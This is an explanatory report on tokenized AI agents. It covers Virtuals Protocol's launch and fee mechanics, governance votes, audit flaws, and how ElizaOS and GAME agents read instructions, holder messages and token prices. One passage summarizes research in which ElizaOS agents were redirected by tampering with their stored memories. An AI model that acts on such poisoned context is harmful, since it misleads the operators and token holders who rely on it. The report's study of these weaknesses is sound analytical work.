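# Tokenized AI agents: who governs them, and whether token markets change their goals

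## What a tokenized AI agent is, and how its market rose and fell

A tokenized AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and has a cryptocurrency token attached to it that anyone can buy and sell. The program might post on social media, entertain fans or invest a fund. The first widely traded examples appeared in October 2024. By early January 2025 such tokens had a combined value of between $15 billion and $20 billion on paper, but they then lost most of it. This raises the questions of who decides what such an agent does, and whether a speculative market pulls the agent, or the people who run it, away from the purpose they announced and toward promoting the token.

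### The agent, the token and what joins them

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, and it does nothing between requests. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a second program that runs in a loop. On each pass, this program sends the model standing instructions (who the agent is, what it is for, how it talks), notes on earlier actions, and new input, such as replies on the social network X. The model returns more text, the program carries out any commands in it, such as publishing a post or sending a payment, and the results go into the next pass. *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*, from the price tracker CoinGecko, defines an agent as a smart program that can act on its own to achieve goals. The definition leaves out who sets those goals, which is usually the operator, the person or team that runs the agent and can edit its instructions, accounts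 and software.

Many agents in this market did less than the definition suggests. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) reports that Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, thought them closer to chatbots with memecoins attached, and barely agents apart from posting on X. If Qureshi was right, their goals are harder to study, because an agent that can only post has to pursue its purpose and promote its token through the same channel, and a reader cannot always tell which a given post is doing.

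A blockchain is a ledger with matching copies on many computers, so that no single company can quietly alter an entry. A wallet is software that keeps a secret key, and whoever has the key can sign transfers of the assets at the matching address. When a project says its agent has a wallet, it means the agent's software can request a signature, though a human may well have the key too. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written whenever somebody sends it a transaction, and a token is a table of balances that such a program keeps. A memecoin is a token named after a joke or an internet meme. Its buyers usually get no claim on any income, so its price depends on attention and on more people buying it.

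An agent's software doesn't need a token. Its instructions and social media accounts are separate from the token's table of balances, and it would run just as well with a worthless token, or none, as long as somebody paid the bills. But a token gives the operator a possible source of money, from trading fees or from tokens kept back at the launch, and it gives strangers a financial reason to care what the agent says next. The token's price also serves as a public score for the agent, updated with every trade, though it may have nothing to do with how well the agent does its job.

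Sources disagree about whether buyers get any say in return. CoinGecko's *Virtuals Protocol*, a profile of the largest platform for launching agents, describes the platform's agent tokens as a form of co-ownership that lets a community invest in agents and govern their development. In *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion*, an August 2026 Motley Fool article republished by the broker Webull, the financial writer Alex Carchidi says of the sector as a whole that buying these coins rarely gave holders any rights.

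### Three ways to attach a token

People unconnected to an AI agent can create its token. The researcher Andy Ayrey developed Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, in 2024. In October of that year, one of its posts prompted an unaffiliated developer to create a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), which Truth Terminal then endorsed. According to Webull, the coin's market capitalization reached $1.2 billion. Neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal had asked for the coin. The case is unusually useful because the agent existed first, so researchers can compare it before and after the coin appeared.

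A launchpad, a service that creates a new token and its first market in a few steps, links an agent to a token from the start. Virtuals Protocol is the main example. Its founders, Jansen Teng and Weekee Tiew, had started a gaming guild in 2021, turned to AI agents in January 2024, and had agent tokens trading by October. An agent's founder pays a fee, and the new token sells along a bonding curve, a formula that raises its price as people buy more of it. If enough people buy, the token moves to a liquidity pool, a locked pair of tokens that anyone can trade against each other. The agent's token is always paired with VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, so demand for agents in general creates demand for VIRTUAL. The platform's showcase agent was Luna, a singer in an AI girl band with more than 500,000 followers on TikTok, according to CoinGecko. When a founder writes an agent's purpose and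 issues its token on the same day, there is no period before the token to compare with, and the founder may have written the purpose with buyers in mind.

The remaining route is to sell a token to fill a treasury. ai16z, whose name plays on "a16z", the abbreviation of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched on the Solana blockchain in October 2024 as a DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, a group that keeps money on a blockchain and in principle decides by token votes or by code. An AI agent was to run a venture fund, with the token holders as partners who would share in the gains. Of the tokens sold by these routes, this one came closest to being a claim on something. The project's mission was itself financial, which complicates any charge that it cared too much about money. By January 2025 The Block was already describing the token as supporting both the fund and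 Eliza, a software framework that other developers could use to build agents. The project later took the name ElizaOS, and in August 2026 its founder declared the token dead.

### From $20 billion to about $3 billion

Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025) dates the sector from the launch of GOAT. About three months later, on January 6, 2025, the sector's market capitalization peaked at $20 billion, according to data from the tracker cookie.fun. It fell 43.5% to $11.3 billion in about a week. Over seven days, VIRTUAL lost 46%, ai16z lost 52%, and Fartcoin, a memecoin that cookie.fun counted among the agent tokens, lost 42%. The token of aixbt, an agent launched through Virtuals, had the smallest loss among the leading tokens, at 28%. Bitcoin stayed at around $95,000, so the fall was not part of a general slump in cryptocurrency.

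The Block gave different totals for the same days: above $15 billion in early January and $12.55 billion on January 13. That is a fall of about a sixth, compared with more than two fifths in cookie.fun's data. Most of the largest tokens fell by nearly half, which fits cookie.fun's figure better. Both sources' totals also overstate the money involved. Market capitalization is the latest price times the number of tokens in circulation, and the latest price may come from a small trade. Holders could not all have sold at that price, so the $8.7 billion drop in a week does not measure money that buyers had paid in.

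Few people in the market thought the fall was the end of it. Blockworks predicted that agents would keep dominating 2025, and cited projections of $93 billion to $170 billion from David Nage of the investment firm Arca and a bull case of $250 billion from another analyst. By February 2025 some agent tokens had lost as much as 90% of their peak value. Coinranking's *AI agent coins*, an undated list from before ai16z changed its name, lists that token at $0.407, 82% below its price in early January. Yellow's *Virtuals Protocol Rises 5% To $0.74 With AI-Agent Tokens Back In Focus* (2026) reports that prices kept falling through the middle of 2025 and that many of the smaller tokens lost their exchange listings or their liquidity altogether. Prices also rallied at times. Coinspeaker's *VIRTUAL Rallies 28% as AI Token Sector Leads Crypto Market Recovery*, written some time after October 2025,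 reports that VIRTUAL gained 65% in a week but was still 78% below its record.

CoinGecko's *Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi*, the Danish edition of its category page, gives the newest sector total, $3.12 billion for 659 coins in September 2026. Carchidi gives a similar figure of $3.2 billion for August 18, from a provider that the article does not name. Both totals include tokens that aren't attached to an agent. Nearly two thirds of CoinGecko's total comes from Venice Token, VIRTUAL, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's FET, and Kite, none of which represents a single agent. Tokens that do were far smaller by then, with aixbt at $22 million and ElizaOS, once worth $2.4 billion, at $1.3 million.

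Trackers also disagree on what belongs in the category. Coinranking's list covered 208 coins that AI agents manage or influence. CoinMarketCap's *Top AI Agents Tokens by Market Capitalization* had 254 in late November 2026, and its top hundred did not include Venice Token, which had made up a quarter of CoinGecko's total two months before. CoinGecko also has a wider category for all AI-related coins, which its *Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) Coins by Market Cap* put at $20.7 billion at one point in 2026. That figure is similar to the agent sector's peak in January 2025, but it covers the wider category.

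VIRTUAL is the platform's currency, not an agent token, but it tracks demand for agents fairly well and is easier to follow than the whole sector.

| Date | Price of VIRTUAL | Below the record high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (record high) | $5.07 | – | Coinspeaker |
| January 13, 2025 | $2.60 | 49% | The Block |
| May 2026 | $0.74 | 85% | Yellow |
| September 2026 | $0.69 | 86% | CoinGecko |
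| Late November 2026 | $0.36 | 93% | CoinMarketCap |

At the November price, the 659 million VIRTUAL in circulation were worth $237 million. The fully diluted valuation, which counts the whole supply of one billion, was about $359 million. Other tokens are far smaller and hardly trade. CoinGecko's *Top Virtuals Protocol Ecosystem Coins by Market Cap* recorded a day on which a token called Pharmachain AI had a market capitalization of under $6,000 and a trading volume of $16. Few people were watching the agents behind tokens like that, and the well-documented cases come almost entirely from the largest tokens.

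### Where the pressure acts, and how holders govern

A token may change an agent in several ways, each requiring different evidence. It may affect the instructions and other text the model reads. An operator can write the token into the standing instructions, or holders can fill their replies to the agent with talk of the price, so that its posts drift toward the subject without anyone editing its instructions. Prompts and logs would show this. The token may instead influence the operator, who owns tokens or collects fees and so has a reason to rewrite the instructions or post from the agent's account by hand. Checking for this requires wallet records and a history of edits. The token may also change what the team works on. A team can spend months on exchange listings and buybacks (using income to buy its own token, which supports the price) while the agent talks exactly as before. An experiment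 on a language model can provide some evidence about the effect of instructions but almost none about how a team spends its time.

Token holders have up to three means of influence. They can vote, but this matters only if the rules provide for a vote and a person or contract carries out the result. They can complain in chat groups or in replies to the agent, which requires no rules but works only as far as the operator listens. They can also sell their tokens if they find a buyer. Selling lowers the price, which hurts an operator who still owns tokens but not one who has already sold theirs.

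Selling tokens is also a poor way to give an operator feedback. In the second week of January 2025, the tokens of a launchpad and an investment DAO, and a token based on a flatulence joke, all fell by between 42% and 52%. These losses seem unlikely to reflect how well any of the three was doing its job. An operator who made decisions based on price that week would have been reacting mostly to sentiment about the whole sector.

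### What would count as mission drift

Mission drift here means a lasting shift of an agent's or project's effort away from its stated mission and toward supporting the token's price. Showing that it happened requires a record of the mission from before the shift, evidence that the effort later went elsewhere and stayed there, and some reason to think the token caused the shift.

The requirement of a documented mission rules out some cases. A coin that someone launched as a joke about a goat has no mission to drift from. Buybacks are not in themselves drift if the published design included them. CoinGecko's profile of Virtuals, for example, presents using the platform's revenue to buy and destroy VIRTUAL as part of how the platform works. A project also has not drifted if its stated mission was never real. A proposed class action against ai16z alleges that people controlled funds that the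 project had advertised as autonomous and run by AI. If that is true, the project misdescribed itself from the start rather than drifting from its mission.

It is hard to tell whether a token's market caused an agent or its project to change. Suppose an agent launched to sing to its fans mentions its own token in half its posts three months later. The operator may have rewritten its instructions after a bad week in the market, which would be good evidence of pressure from the token. But the fans may have kept asking about the price, or a newer model may have begun imitating the accounts around it. Projects also follow trends, and Blockworks counted several within a single year, from AI memecoins to agents, then agent frameworks, investment DAOs and swarms of agents, and finally a blend of AI with decentralized finance. A team that changed its plans to match these trends might have been chasing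 token buyers, or might have thought the new idea was better.

Evidence that can separate these explanations includes an operator's stated reason for changing the plan, dated edits that mention the token, the agent's record under the same team before the token existed, and the record of a similar agent without a token. Timing alone is weaker evidence, even with a crash as sharp as that of January 2025. A falling price gives an operator who still owns tokens more reason to promote them, but it gives one who depends on trading fees less reason to continue. Either a burst of promotion or a sudden silence would fit the theory that the token caused the change, so a change that coincides with the crash is not enough to confirm it.

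## What Virtuals Protocol gives token holders and founders

A launchpad's rules show how founders earn money and what token holders may vote on. They can show where a token might put pressure on an agent's makers, but not whether the makers gave in to it. Virtuals Protocol has rewritten its rules several times since October 2024, and guides to the platform often repeat figures from older versions. Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol*, for example, gives a fee of 100 VIRTUAL for launching an agent. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026) checked the fees against the platform's documentation on October 7. It found no base fee for creating an agent, but the documentation's example of issuing a token for one included a 100 VIRTUAL fee.

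### From the launch fee to a locked pool

An agent can use Virtuals without having its own token. A founder who wants one pays the launch fee, and the token then goes on sale for VIRTUAL along the bonding curve, where the founder can buy first. In an example from Pear by Virtuals, written when VIRTUAL cost about $1.50, a founder who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL on the opening purchase receives 24.8% of the tokens, which brings the token's market capitalization to 10,600 VIRTUAL.

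Both figures fit a constant-product curve, a pricing rule that many decentralized exchanges use:

V × T = k

Here V is the amount of VIRTUAL that the curve counts as its balance, T is the number of agent tokens still in it, and k is a constant. The price of one token is V ÷ T, so every purchase raises the price by adding VIRTUAL and removing tokens. Suppose the curve opens with T at one billion and V at 6,000, which makes k 6 trillion. A 1% fee takes 20 of the founder's 2,000 VIRTUAL, and the other 1,980 raise V to 7,980. T then falls to 6 trillion ÷ 7,980, or about 751.9 million, and the founder receives the difference, 248.1 million tokens. The new price is about 0.0000106 VIRTUAL per token, or about 10,600 VIRTUAL for a billion tokens. The opening balance of 6,000 is an inference from the example, but it reproduces both results.

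The token "graduates" at 42,000 VIRTUAL, according to Coin Bureau. If that means 42,000 VIRTUAL from buyers on top of the opening balance, V is then 48,000, T is 125 million and the price is 64 times the opening price. On paper, the founder's 248.1 million tokens would be worth about 95,000 VIRTUAL, more than twice what all the buyers had put in. Selling them all to the curve just before graduation would bring in only about 31,600 VIRTUAL and cut the price by almost nine tenths. The founder would still receive nearly 16 times what they paid, even if the agent had done nothing useful.

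Because the threshold is set in VIRTUAL, its dollar value changes with the token's price. At the record price of January 2025, 42,000 VIRTUAL cost about $213,000, but by late November 2026 they cost about $15,000. Graduation is therefore a much weaker sign of demand now than it was during the boom.

A token may be able to graduate without outside demand. Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025), an audit of 43 of the platform's contracts, describes a way to force graduation with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. A founder could borrow enough VIRTUAL to buy past the threshold, sell the tokens in the new market and repay the loan. The token would then qualify for a share of the platform's rewards.

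At graduation, the contracts move the token to a liquidity pool on Uniswap, a decentralized exchange. Whoever supplies a pool normally receives pool tokens, which can be redeemed for its contents. Virtuals locks these pool tokens for ten years, so a founder cannot empty the pool and leave. The founder can still sell agent tokens into the pool, which removes VIRTUAL from it.

Each trade on the standard route carries a 1% fee, of which the creator normally gets 70% and the platform's treasury 30%. Forkast describes the split as an immediate incentive for creators to build liquidity and interest in their agents. Creators earn the same fee on purchases and sales, so a panic sell-off can earn them as much as a rally of the same volume.

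Ordinary holders get none of this fee just by owning the agent's token. Coin Bureau warns that a token brings shares in a company, ownership of the agent's software or an enforceable claim on its revenue only if the project's contracts or legal agreements provide them. Holders of VIRTUAL are in a similar position. DefiLlama's *$VIRTUAL Token Rights* (2026) listed no active buyback, burn or dividend in May 2026, although CoinGecko's profile mentions buybacks of VIRTUAL. The confusion may have arisen from an announcement described in Alea Research's *Spotlight*. Virtuals said it would spend nearly 13 million VIRTUAL of trading revenue on agent tokens over 30 days, and some commentators took this to mean that it would also buy back and burn VIRTUAL.

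### What token holders can vote on

*Virtual Protocol, create co-ownership AI agents* (rya-sge, 2024) reproduces much of the platform's early documentation, which promised token holders a say in what an agent is like. The design divides an agent into "cores" for thinking, voice and appearance. The cognitive core is a language model and the material that gives the agent its backstory, personality and skills. Outsiders can submit a retrained model or new data for a core. Holders delegate their votes to validators, who decide whether the submission becomes part of the agent. A new model or backstory could change what an agent tries to do, so holders can influence its goals, at least on paper.

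Virtuals built much of this system. In the contracts that Code4rena's researchers examined in April and May 2025, each agent gets its own DAO, often called a sub-DAO, along with its permanent token and pool. Validators vote by comparing a submitted model with the current one, and a contract converts their choices into a rating similar to chess Elo scores. If the proposal passes, the contract records the submitted model as the agent's current one.

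This vote does not give token holders control of an agent's purpose, for three reasons. Validators judge which of two models is better, not what the agent should be for. The vote also changes only an entry on the blockchain, so somebody still has to load the new model onto the servers that run the agent. Finally, buying the agent's token does not bring a vote in its DAO. To get one, a holder has to deposit agent tokens and VIRTUAL in the pool, then stake the pool tokens received in return, which means locking them in another contract.

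Founders start well ahead in voting power. The launch contract stakes the pool's initial liquidity, and the auditors' test scripts treat the resulting votes as the founder's. The code also allows "private" agents, for which the contract refuses every stake after the first, so outsiders can't gain votes by staking. In a test on a copy of the live blockchain, the auditors labeled one agent's deployer, the account that had launched it, as the main holder of its voting tokens. The test covered only one agent, but the contracts would tend to produce that result unless many outsiders staked.

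The audit also found that anyone could take a large holder's votes by staking the smallest possible amount in that holder's name and, in the same step, appointing themselves as the holder's delegate. By doing this to several large holders, an attacker could gather a majority and submit a malicious proposal. Another flaw gave each new validator the score of someone who had voted on every past proposal, so validators could collect full rewards without ever voting. Code4rena rated both flaws as high severity, but Virtuals marked both as "informative". That suggests these votes controlled little of value, although the team may simply have disagreed about the severity. Coin Bureau points out that the published audit does not show which problems the team later fixed.

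Holders of VIRTUAL vote in a separate system that covers the whole platform. They lock their tokens for up to two years and receive veVIRTUAL, voting power that they cannot sell and that shrinks toward zero by the unlock date. DefiLlama notes that they cannot delegate it either. PANews' *Virtuals Protocol Announces Governance Portal Now Live* (2025) describes the procedure, which began on July 1, 2025. A wallet with at least 0.10% of all veVIRTUAL can make a proposal. After 72 hours of discussion, the system records everyone's balance and opens a 72-hour vote. A proposal passes by simple majority, provided that at least 25% of all veVIRTUAL is used to vote.

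The first proposals were about money. One would set up a foundation to support the platform's growth. Another would put 1% of the VIRTUAL supply into a fund to protect more than 150 agent launches from snipers, according to CoinMarketCal's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* (2025). Snipers are traders who use bots to buy tokens in the first seconds of a launch and resell them to slower buyers. The fund would also pay extra tokens to people who had staked VIRTUAL.

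The remaining proposal offered performance pay to Virgen Labs, the platform's team. Holders approved it in July 2025, according to Bitcoin Sistemi's *Reason Behind Today’s Notable Altcoin Surge Is Now Clear*. The team gets 2% of the supply, or 20 million VIRTUAL, when the token's 30-day average price reaches $10, and the same again at $20 and at $40. Each award also requires more than $10 million of trading a day, and the team receives it gradually over 36 months. At those prices, the awards would be worth $200 million, $400 million and $800 million.

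The averaging and slow release are a sensible precaution because they keep the team from benefiting from a brief price spike. But the plan measures performance only by the price of VIRTUAL, with no milestones for how well agents work or how many people use them. VIRTUAL cost $1.73 when PANews' *Early proposal from Virtuals co-founders* (2025) covered the plan in November 2025, and by late November 2026 it would have had to rise about 28-fold to reach the lowest target. Such a distant target may not affect anyone's daily decisions.

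None of these proposals would change any agent's purpose, though they could affect agents through funding. PANews and Bitcoin Sistemi do not report turnout for the pay vote. If the platform applied its own quorum rule, at least a quarter of all veVIRTUAL was voted, but those votes could have come from a few large wallets.

Holders of an individual agent's token have also voted. In November 2025 the team behind Pilot3, a crypto market analysis tool, asked its holders to approve a relaunch with a new token. The vote was 82.4 million tokens in favor (96.1%) and 3.3 million against. Turnout was about 11.5% of the supply that counted for governance, just above the required 10%. The vote took place off the blockchain, so holders relied on the team rather than a smart contract to carry out the result.

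Under the relaunch plan, users who held or staked more tokens would get more AI requests and analysis. This gives people a reason to buy the token and directs some of the team's work toward creating that reason, but the agent's purpose is still to analyze markets. The team asked holders for approval before publishing how many new tokens they would receive. It also planned bonuses for those who had staked or held the longest, which gave them a financial reason to vote yes whatever they thought of the product.

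### How the launch rules changed

The original bonding curve favored the earliest buyers, which gave bots an advantage over people. In April 2025 Virtuals introduced Genesis, which DWF Labs describes as an attempt to allocate new tokens by activity and involvement instead of capital or speed. According to CryptoSlate's *Virtuals debuts veVIRTUAL staking to boost rewards for Genesis launchpad users*, users had 24 hours to exchange points and VIRTUAL for a share of 37.5% of an agent's tokens. Each user could get at most 0.5% of the supply, so selling the whole allocation required at least 75 users. Another 12.5% went into the pool and 50% to the team.

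Users could earn points by staking, holding certain tokens or creating content. The newsletter Bankless reported in spring 2025 that Virtuals and Kaito, a company that tracks crypto discussion online, had automated the rewards for content, known as "Yapping Points", so users no longer had to submit their posts by hand. Because the platform rewarded people for posting, some of the token talk that agents read in their replies on X may have come from people collecting points.

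By October 2025 Virtuals had concluded that Genesis had become what Bankless, in its account of the replacement, called a farming game. Points expired after 30 days, so users moved from launch to launch, using their points and selling the tokens they received. Founders had little income besides trading fees. They owned half the token supply, but Genesis had no schedule for releasing it and no built-in way to raise money from it.

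The new model, Unicorn, dropped the presale and the points. Trading opens to everyone after a 24-hour period for reviewing the project. To deter snipers, the contract taxes the earliest purchases at 99% and lowers the rate to 1% over time. Datawallet reports that the decline takes 98 minutes, and by October 2026 Coin Bureau also listed shorter options. The tax proceeds buy back the agent's own token, so the design gives the price some support from the first minutes. Each launch also gives 2% of its supply to people who stake VIRTUAL and 3% to active users of the platform.

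Genesis rewarded users for collecting points and selling quickly, while Unicorn rewards them for picking a token early and, through the 2%, for holding VIRTUAL. The change was larger for founders, because their main source of money became the automatic sale of their own tokens as the price rose.

In 2026 Virtuals reorganized its launch terms into modules that founders can choose from. Value The Markets' *Understanding the New Modular Features of Virtuals Protocol for Crypto Launches* lists four: Automated Capital Formation, 60 Days, Titan and Fair Launch. Automated Capital Formation keeps Unicorn's main feature, with 25% of the supply for programmed fundraising and another 25% for the team. Titan is for established projects and requires a valuation of at least $50 million and $500,000 of liquidity. The liquidity is paid in VIRTUAL according to the exchange MEXC, but in the dollar-backed token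 USDC according to LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders*.

The 60 Days module comes closest to protecting buyers from a founder who loses interest. Dubey's *Virtuals Protocol Debuts 60-Day Trial for Founders, VIRTUAL Shows Signs of Life* describes how a founder launches a token and has 60 days to decide whether to commit to the project. If the founder walks away, the contracts drain the pool and refund eligible holders, though Coin Bureau cautions that they may not recover the full price. The founder makes this decision, so a holder who thinks the agent has abandoned its purpose cannot force a refund if the founder wants to continue.

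Virtuals also still pays for attention through a program called Hyperboost, which Coin Bureau says rewards trading and content for 14 days after a token graduates. LeoDex counts more than 44,000 projects launched since October 2024, so a new founder has many competitors and reason to want the extra posts.

### What Unicorn pays a founder

Under Unicorn, the team receives half of the supply. The contracts sell half of that share, 250 million tokens out of a billion, through automatic orders as the token's fully diluted valuation (FDV) rises from $2 million to $160 million. In terms of price, the sales begin at $0.002 per token and end at $0.16. Bankless describes the distribution as linear. If this means that the contracts sell the same number of tokens for each cent of increase, the number sold by the time the price reaches p is

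q = 250 million × (p − 0.002) ÷ 0.158

and the average sale price is halfway between $0.002 and p. At an FDV of $50 million, p is $0.05. The contracts have then sold about 76 million tokens at an average of $0.026, for just under $2 million.

| Highest FDV reached | Tokens sold | Founder's income from sales |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0 | $0 |
| $10 million | 12.7 million | $76,000 |
| $50 million | 75.9 million | $2.0 million |
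| $100 million | 155.1 million | $7.9 million |
| $160 million | 250 million | $20.3 million |

The income grows roughly with the square of the valuation, because a higher price means both more tokens sold and more money for each. Income at a $100 million valuation is therefore about four times income at $50 million. The exact totals depend on how the orders are spaced. If the contracts instead sold the same number of tokens for each equal percentage increase in price, selling all 250 million tokens would bring in about $9 million.

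These sales depend on the highest price the token reaches. Once buyers have filled the orders as the price rises, the team has its money even if the price collapses a week later. A founder who expects interest to fade therefore has a reason to promote the token hard and early, whether or not the agent is ready.

The team's other 250 million tokens unlock a year after launch and become available over the following six months, or at once if the FDV reaches $160 million. At an FDV of $50 million they would be worth $12.5 million on paper, over six times what the automatic sales would have brought in by then. A founder who believes the project can last therefore has more to gain from the price in 12 to 18 months than from an early spike, though a founder who doubts it has less reason to wait.

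A $160 million valuation shows demand for a token, but it does not by itself show that anyone uses the agent or that the agent does what its founder promised. Bankless argues that any project that reaches that figure will have demonstrated real traction, yet Fartcoin, a joke token, reached a far higher valuation. Most founders' tokens will not get near $160 million. A Unicorn token that peaked at an FDV of $22 million, roughly the market capitalization of aixbt in September 2026, would have brought its founder about $380,000 from these sales. The founder of a token that never passed $2 million would have received nothing from them and would depend on trading fees and whatever the agent could earn.

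### Trading fees and income from services

A creator receives 70% of a 1% trading fee, or $70,000 on $10 million of trading. Unicorn's automatic sales bring in $2 million by the time a token's FDV reaches $50 million, and a creator would need about $280 million of trading to earn that much from fees. Fees therefore bring in less than the automatic sales when a token's price rises sharply, but they start with the first trade and don't require the price to rise.

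Agents can also earn money by doing work. Virtuals runs the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of contracts through which agents hire each other. A client agent creates a job, a provider proposes a price, and the client puts the money in escrow. When the provider delivers, the client or a separate evaluator approves or rejects the work, and the contract either pays the provider or refunds the client. People can order jobs too, through a service called Butler. ACP accepts payment in USDC, so an agent can earn from its work without anyone buying its token.

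As of October 7, 2026, the platform's tracker reported 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in total agent revenue, or about $1.79 per job. Coin Bureau picked out three agents with working services:

| Agent | Service | Jobs | Reported revenue | Trading that would earn a creator the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethy AI | Automated blockchain transactions | 1.1 million | $572,800 | $82 million |
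| Axelrod | Trading and allocating capital | 41,600 | $28,100 | $4.0 million |
| Otto AI | Market intelligence | 56,600 | $18,000 | $2.6 million |

For Axelrod and Otto, $10 million of trading would earn the creator more than the agent's total reported service revenue. Ethy has earned far more, so an agent on this platform can have a substantial business apart from its token. But it averages only about 52 cents a job, so it needs roughly 134,000 jobs to match the fees on $10 million of trading. The comparison also favors the services, because their revenue is counted before costs such as computing, while the creator of a busy token has few further costs in collecting the fee.

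Platform-wide totals support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Coin Bureau reports $529,198 in fees for the 30 days to October 7, of which the treasury kept $159,883. The remaining $369,000 or so is close to the 70% that creators normally receive. Virtuals reports that ACP has operated for more than 18 months, so agents' service revenue has averaged at most about $227,000 a month. Creators together probably earned more from trading in those 30 days, long after the boom had ended, than agents earn from services in an average month. But service revenue may have been well above its average by October, which would narrow the gap or might close it.

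The service figures come from the platform and no one has audited them. They also include jobs that agents do for other agents, and some of that demand may depend on subsidies. In February 2026 Virtuals announced a program to distribute up to $1 million a month to qualifying agents, more than four times the average monthly revenue from services. The program gives operators a reason to increase the number of paid jobs, just as trading fees give operators who live on them a reason to increase trading. Coin Bureau found no public data on how many customers return, and such data would help to show whether people value the work.

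## Who can change an agent's instructions, accounts and money

The person who runs an agent's servers has a lot of power over it, because they have to load any change that a vote approves. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto investment agents, treats ElizaOS, which is open source, and GAME, which Virtuals developed, as the dominant software frameworks. Neither framework's documentation describes a step that consults token holders. An operator could add such a step, but outsiders would struggle to check, because the public cannot audit an individual ElizaOS agent's plugin setup, as Yu and colleagues point out.

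### The parts of an ElizaOS agent

An ElizaOS agent starts from a character file, which the operator writes. elizaOS's *Character Interface* requires only a name and a "bio", which can be one sentence. Optional fields cover the system prompt (standing instructions for the model), character traits, topics, sample conversations and posts, writing style, background knowledge, plugins, settings, and secrets such as passwords. The interface has no separate field for a goal, so the operator writes the agent's aims into the bio or the system prompt in ordinary prose. It also has no standard field for a token or a vote.

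An operator could therefore turn an entertainer into a promoter by adding a sentence to the system prompt and a few sample posts about the token. The documentation recommends keeping a history of changes to the file, but an operator doesn't have to keep one or show it to anyone.

Plugins supply the rest of what the agent can read and do. Their providers collect information and add it to the model's input as text. The standard ones add the recent conversation, details about the people in it and the time. elizaOS's *Developer Guide* to its plugin for the Solana blockchain describes a provider that adds the total dollar value of the agent's wallet, its token balances and the price of SOL, Solana's own currency. The plugin refreshes these figures every two minutes. If the wallet contains the agent's own token, a fall in that token's price will normally reduce the total, so the model's input can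 reflect the fall even if nobody mentions it.

Actions are the things the model can choose to do, such as replying, sending tokens or swapping one token for another. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which the framework's developers introduced it, lists an action called "executeSwapForDAO". The name suggests a trade on behalf of a DAO, but the paper does not include the action's code, so it does not show whether the DAO votes first. The paper's sample code for an ordinary swap refuses the trade if a trust score falls below a minimum.

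Evaluators run after the agent responds. They extract facts from the conversation, update a record of the agent's relationships and assess how the exchange went. The framework stores the results, which can later become part of the model's input.

Gao and colleagues emphasize that every part of Eliza is an ordinary program "under the full control of its user", meaning the developer who runs the agent. This appeals to developers, but token holders have only as much control as the developer chooses to give them.

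### One message from a token holder

Suppose a holder writes in an agent's channel on the chat service Discord that its token has fallen 40%, and asks what the agent will do about it. elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* describes what happens next:

1. The program saves the message to memory. It does this before deciding whether to reply, so even a message that the agent ignores can appear in the conversation history that the model reads later.
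2. The program decides whether to respond. It always answers direct messages, but in a channel it usually asks a small language model, whose input includes the character description and recent messages. The price complaint can enter a model's input here.
3. If the small model chooses to respond, the providers assemble a fuller input for a larger model. This can contain the complaint, other holders' messages, stored information about the person and, with the Solana plugin, the wallet's current value.
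4. The larger model returns its reasoning, a list of actions and the text of a reply. The program discards the reply if a newer message has arrived in the same channel.
5. The program carries out the actions. For most messages that means posting the reply, but with the right plugin and a funded wallet it could mean buying tokens.
6. The evaluators may store new facts, for example that this person owns the token and is worried about its price. Those facts can return in the input for a later conversation.

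None of these steps checks the writer's token holdings or a vote, so someone with no tokens could send the same message with the same effect. The steps also leave the character file unchanged, so comparing old and new versions of the file would not reveal this form of pressure.

On X, the operator's settings affect whose posts the model reads. According to elizaOS's *Developer Guide* to its X plugin, the program can fetch up to 100 posts at a time and score each one by its author, age and relevance:

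score = 3 × author + 2 × recency + 5 × relevance

Each factor is scored from 0 to 10, so the maximum is 100. An ordinary author gets 5 points, but any author on the operator's list of target accounts gets 10, which raises the final score by 15. If an operator put large token holders on that list, the agent would be more likely to reply to their posts. A verified account with many followers can also reach 10 if the agent has interacted with it before, which favors well-known crypto commentators whether or not they own the token.

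The plugin can also write unprompted posts. Once the operator switches this on, it posts every 90 to 180 minutes by default, and the model's input includes recent posts and trending topics. During a crash like that of January 2025, a trending topic could bring price news into an agent's input even if its followers were discussing something else.

People can influence an agent without holding its token or having the operator's permission. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) changed the behavior of ElizaOS agents by tampering with their stored context. Letting only token holders vote would therefore not prevent others from influencing an agent, and an operator who controls the agent's files does not completely control what it does.

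### Where a GAME agent's goal is written

In GAME, a developer writes an agent's goal as a line of text in their own program. Socket's *@virtuals-protocol/game*, a software security company's copy of the instructions for Virtuals' developer kit, shows a developer creating an agent with a name, a goal, a description and a list of workers.

A high-level planner reads the goal and keeps generating tasks that should contribute to it. It assigns each task to a worker, a simpler agent with a narrower job, which chooses among functions the developer has written. If the goal is to entertain fans, the planner might generate the task of starting a conversation about a new song and pass it to a worker for X, which would call a function that publishes a post. If the developer changed the goal to raising awareness of the token, the same planner, worker and function would publish promotional posts.

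Virtuals' *GAME* describes a game world on Roblox, an online gaming platform, where ten agents each had their own personality and goals. One was Ignacio Morales, a raider whose goal was to cause as much chaos as possible and rob the rich. The developers wrote this goal into a "character card", which the planner received along with the state of the game, the character's earlier actions and its long-term memory. The developers had asked for his robberies, so they aren't evidence that his values drifted.

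A developer also writes the function that tells a GAME agent about its surroundings. In the instructions' example, the function returns a health score and an inventory, but a developer could also make it return the token's price. An agent that searches X may find price news there even if the developer doesn't supply it.

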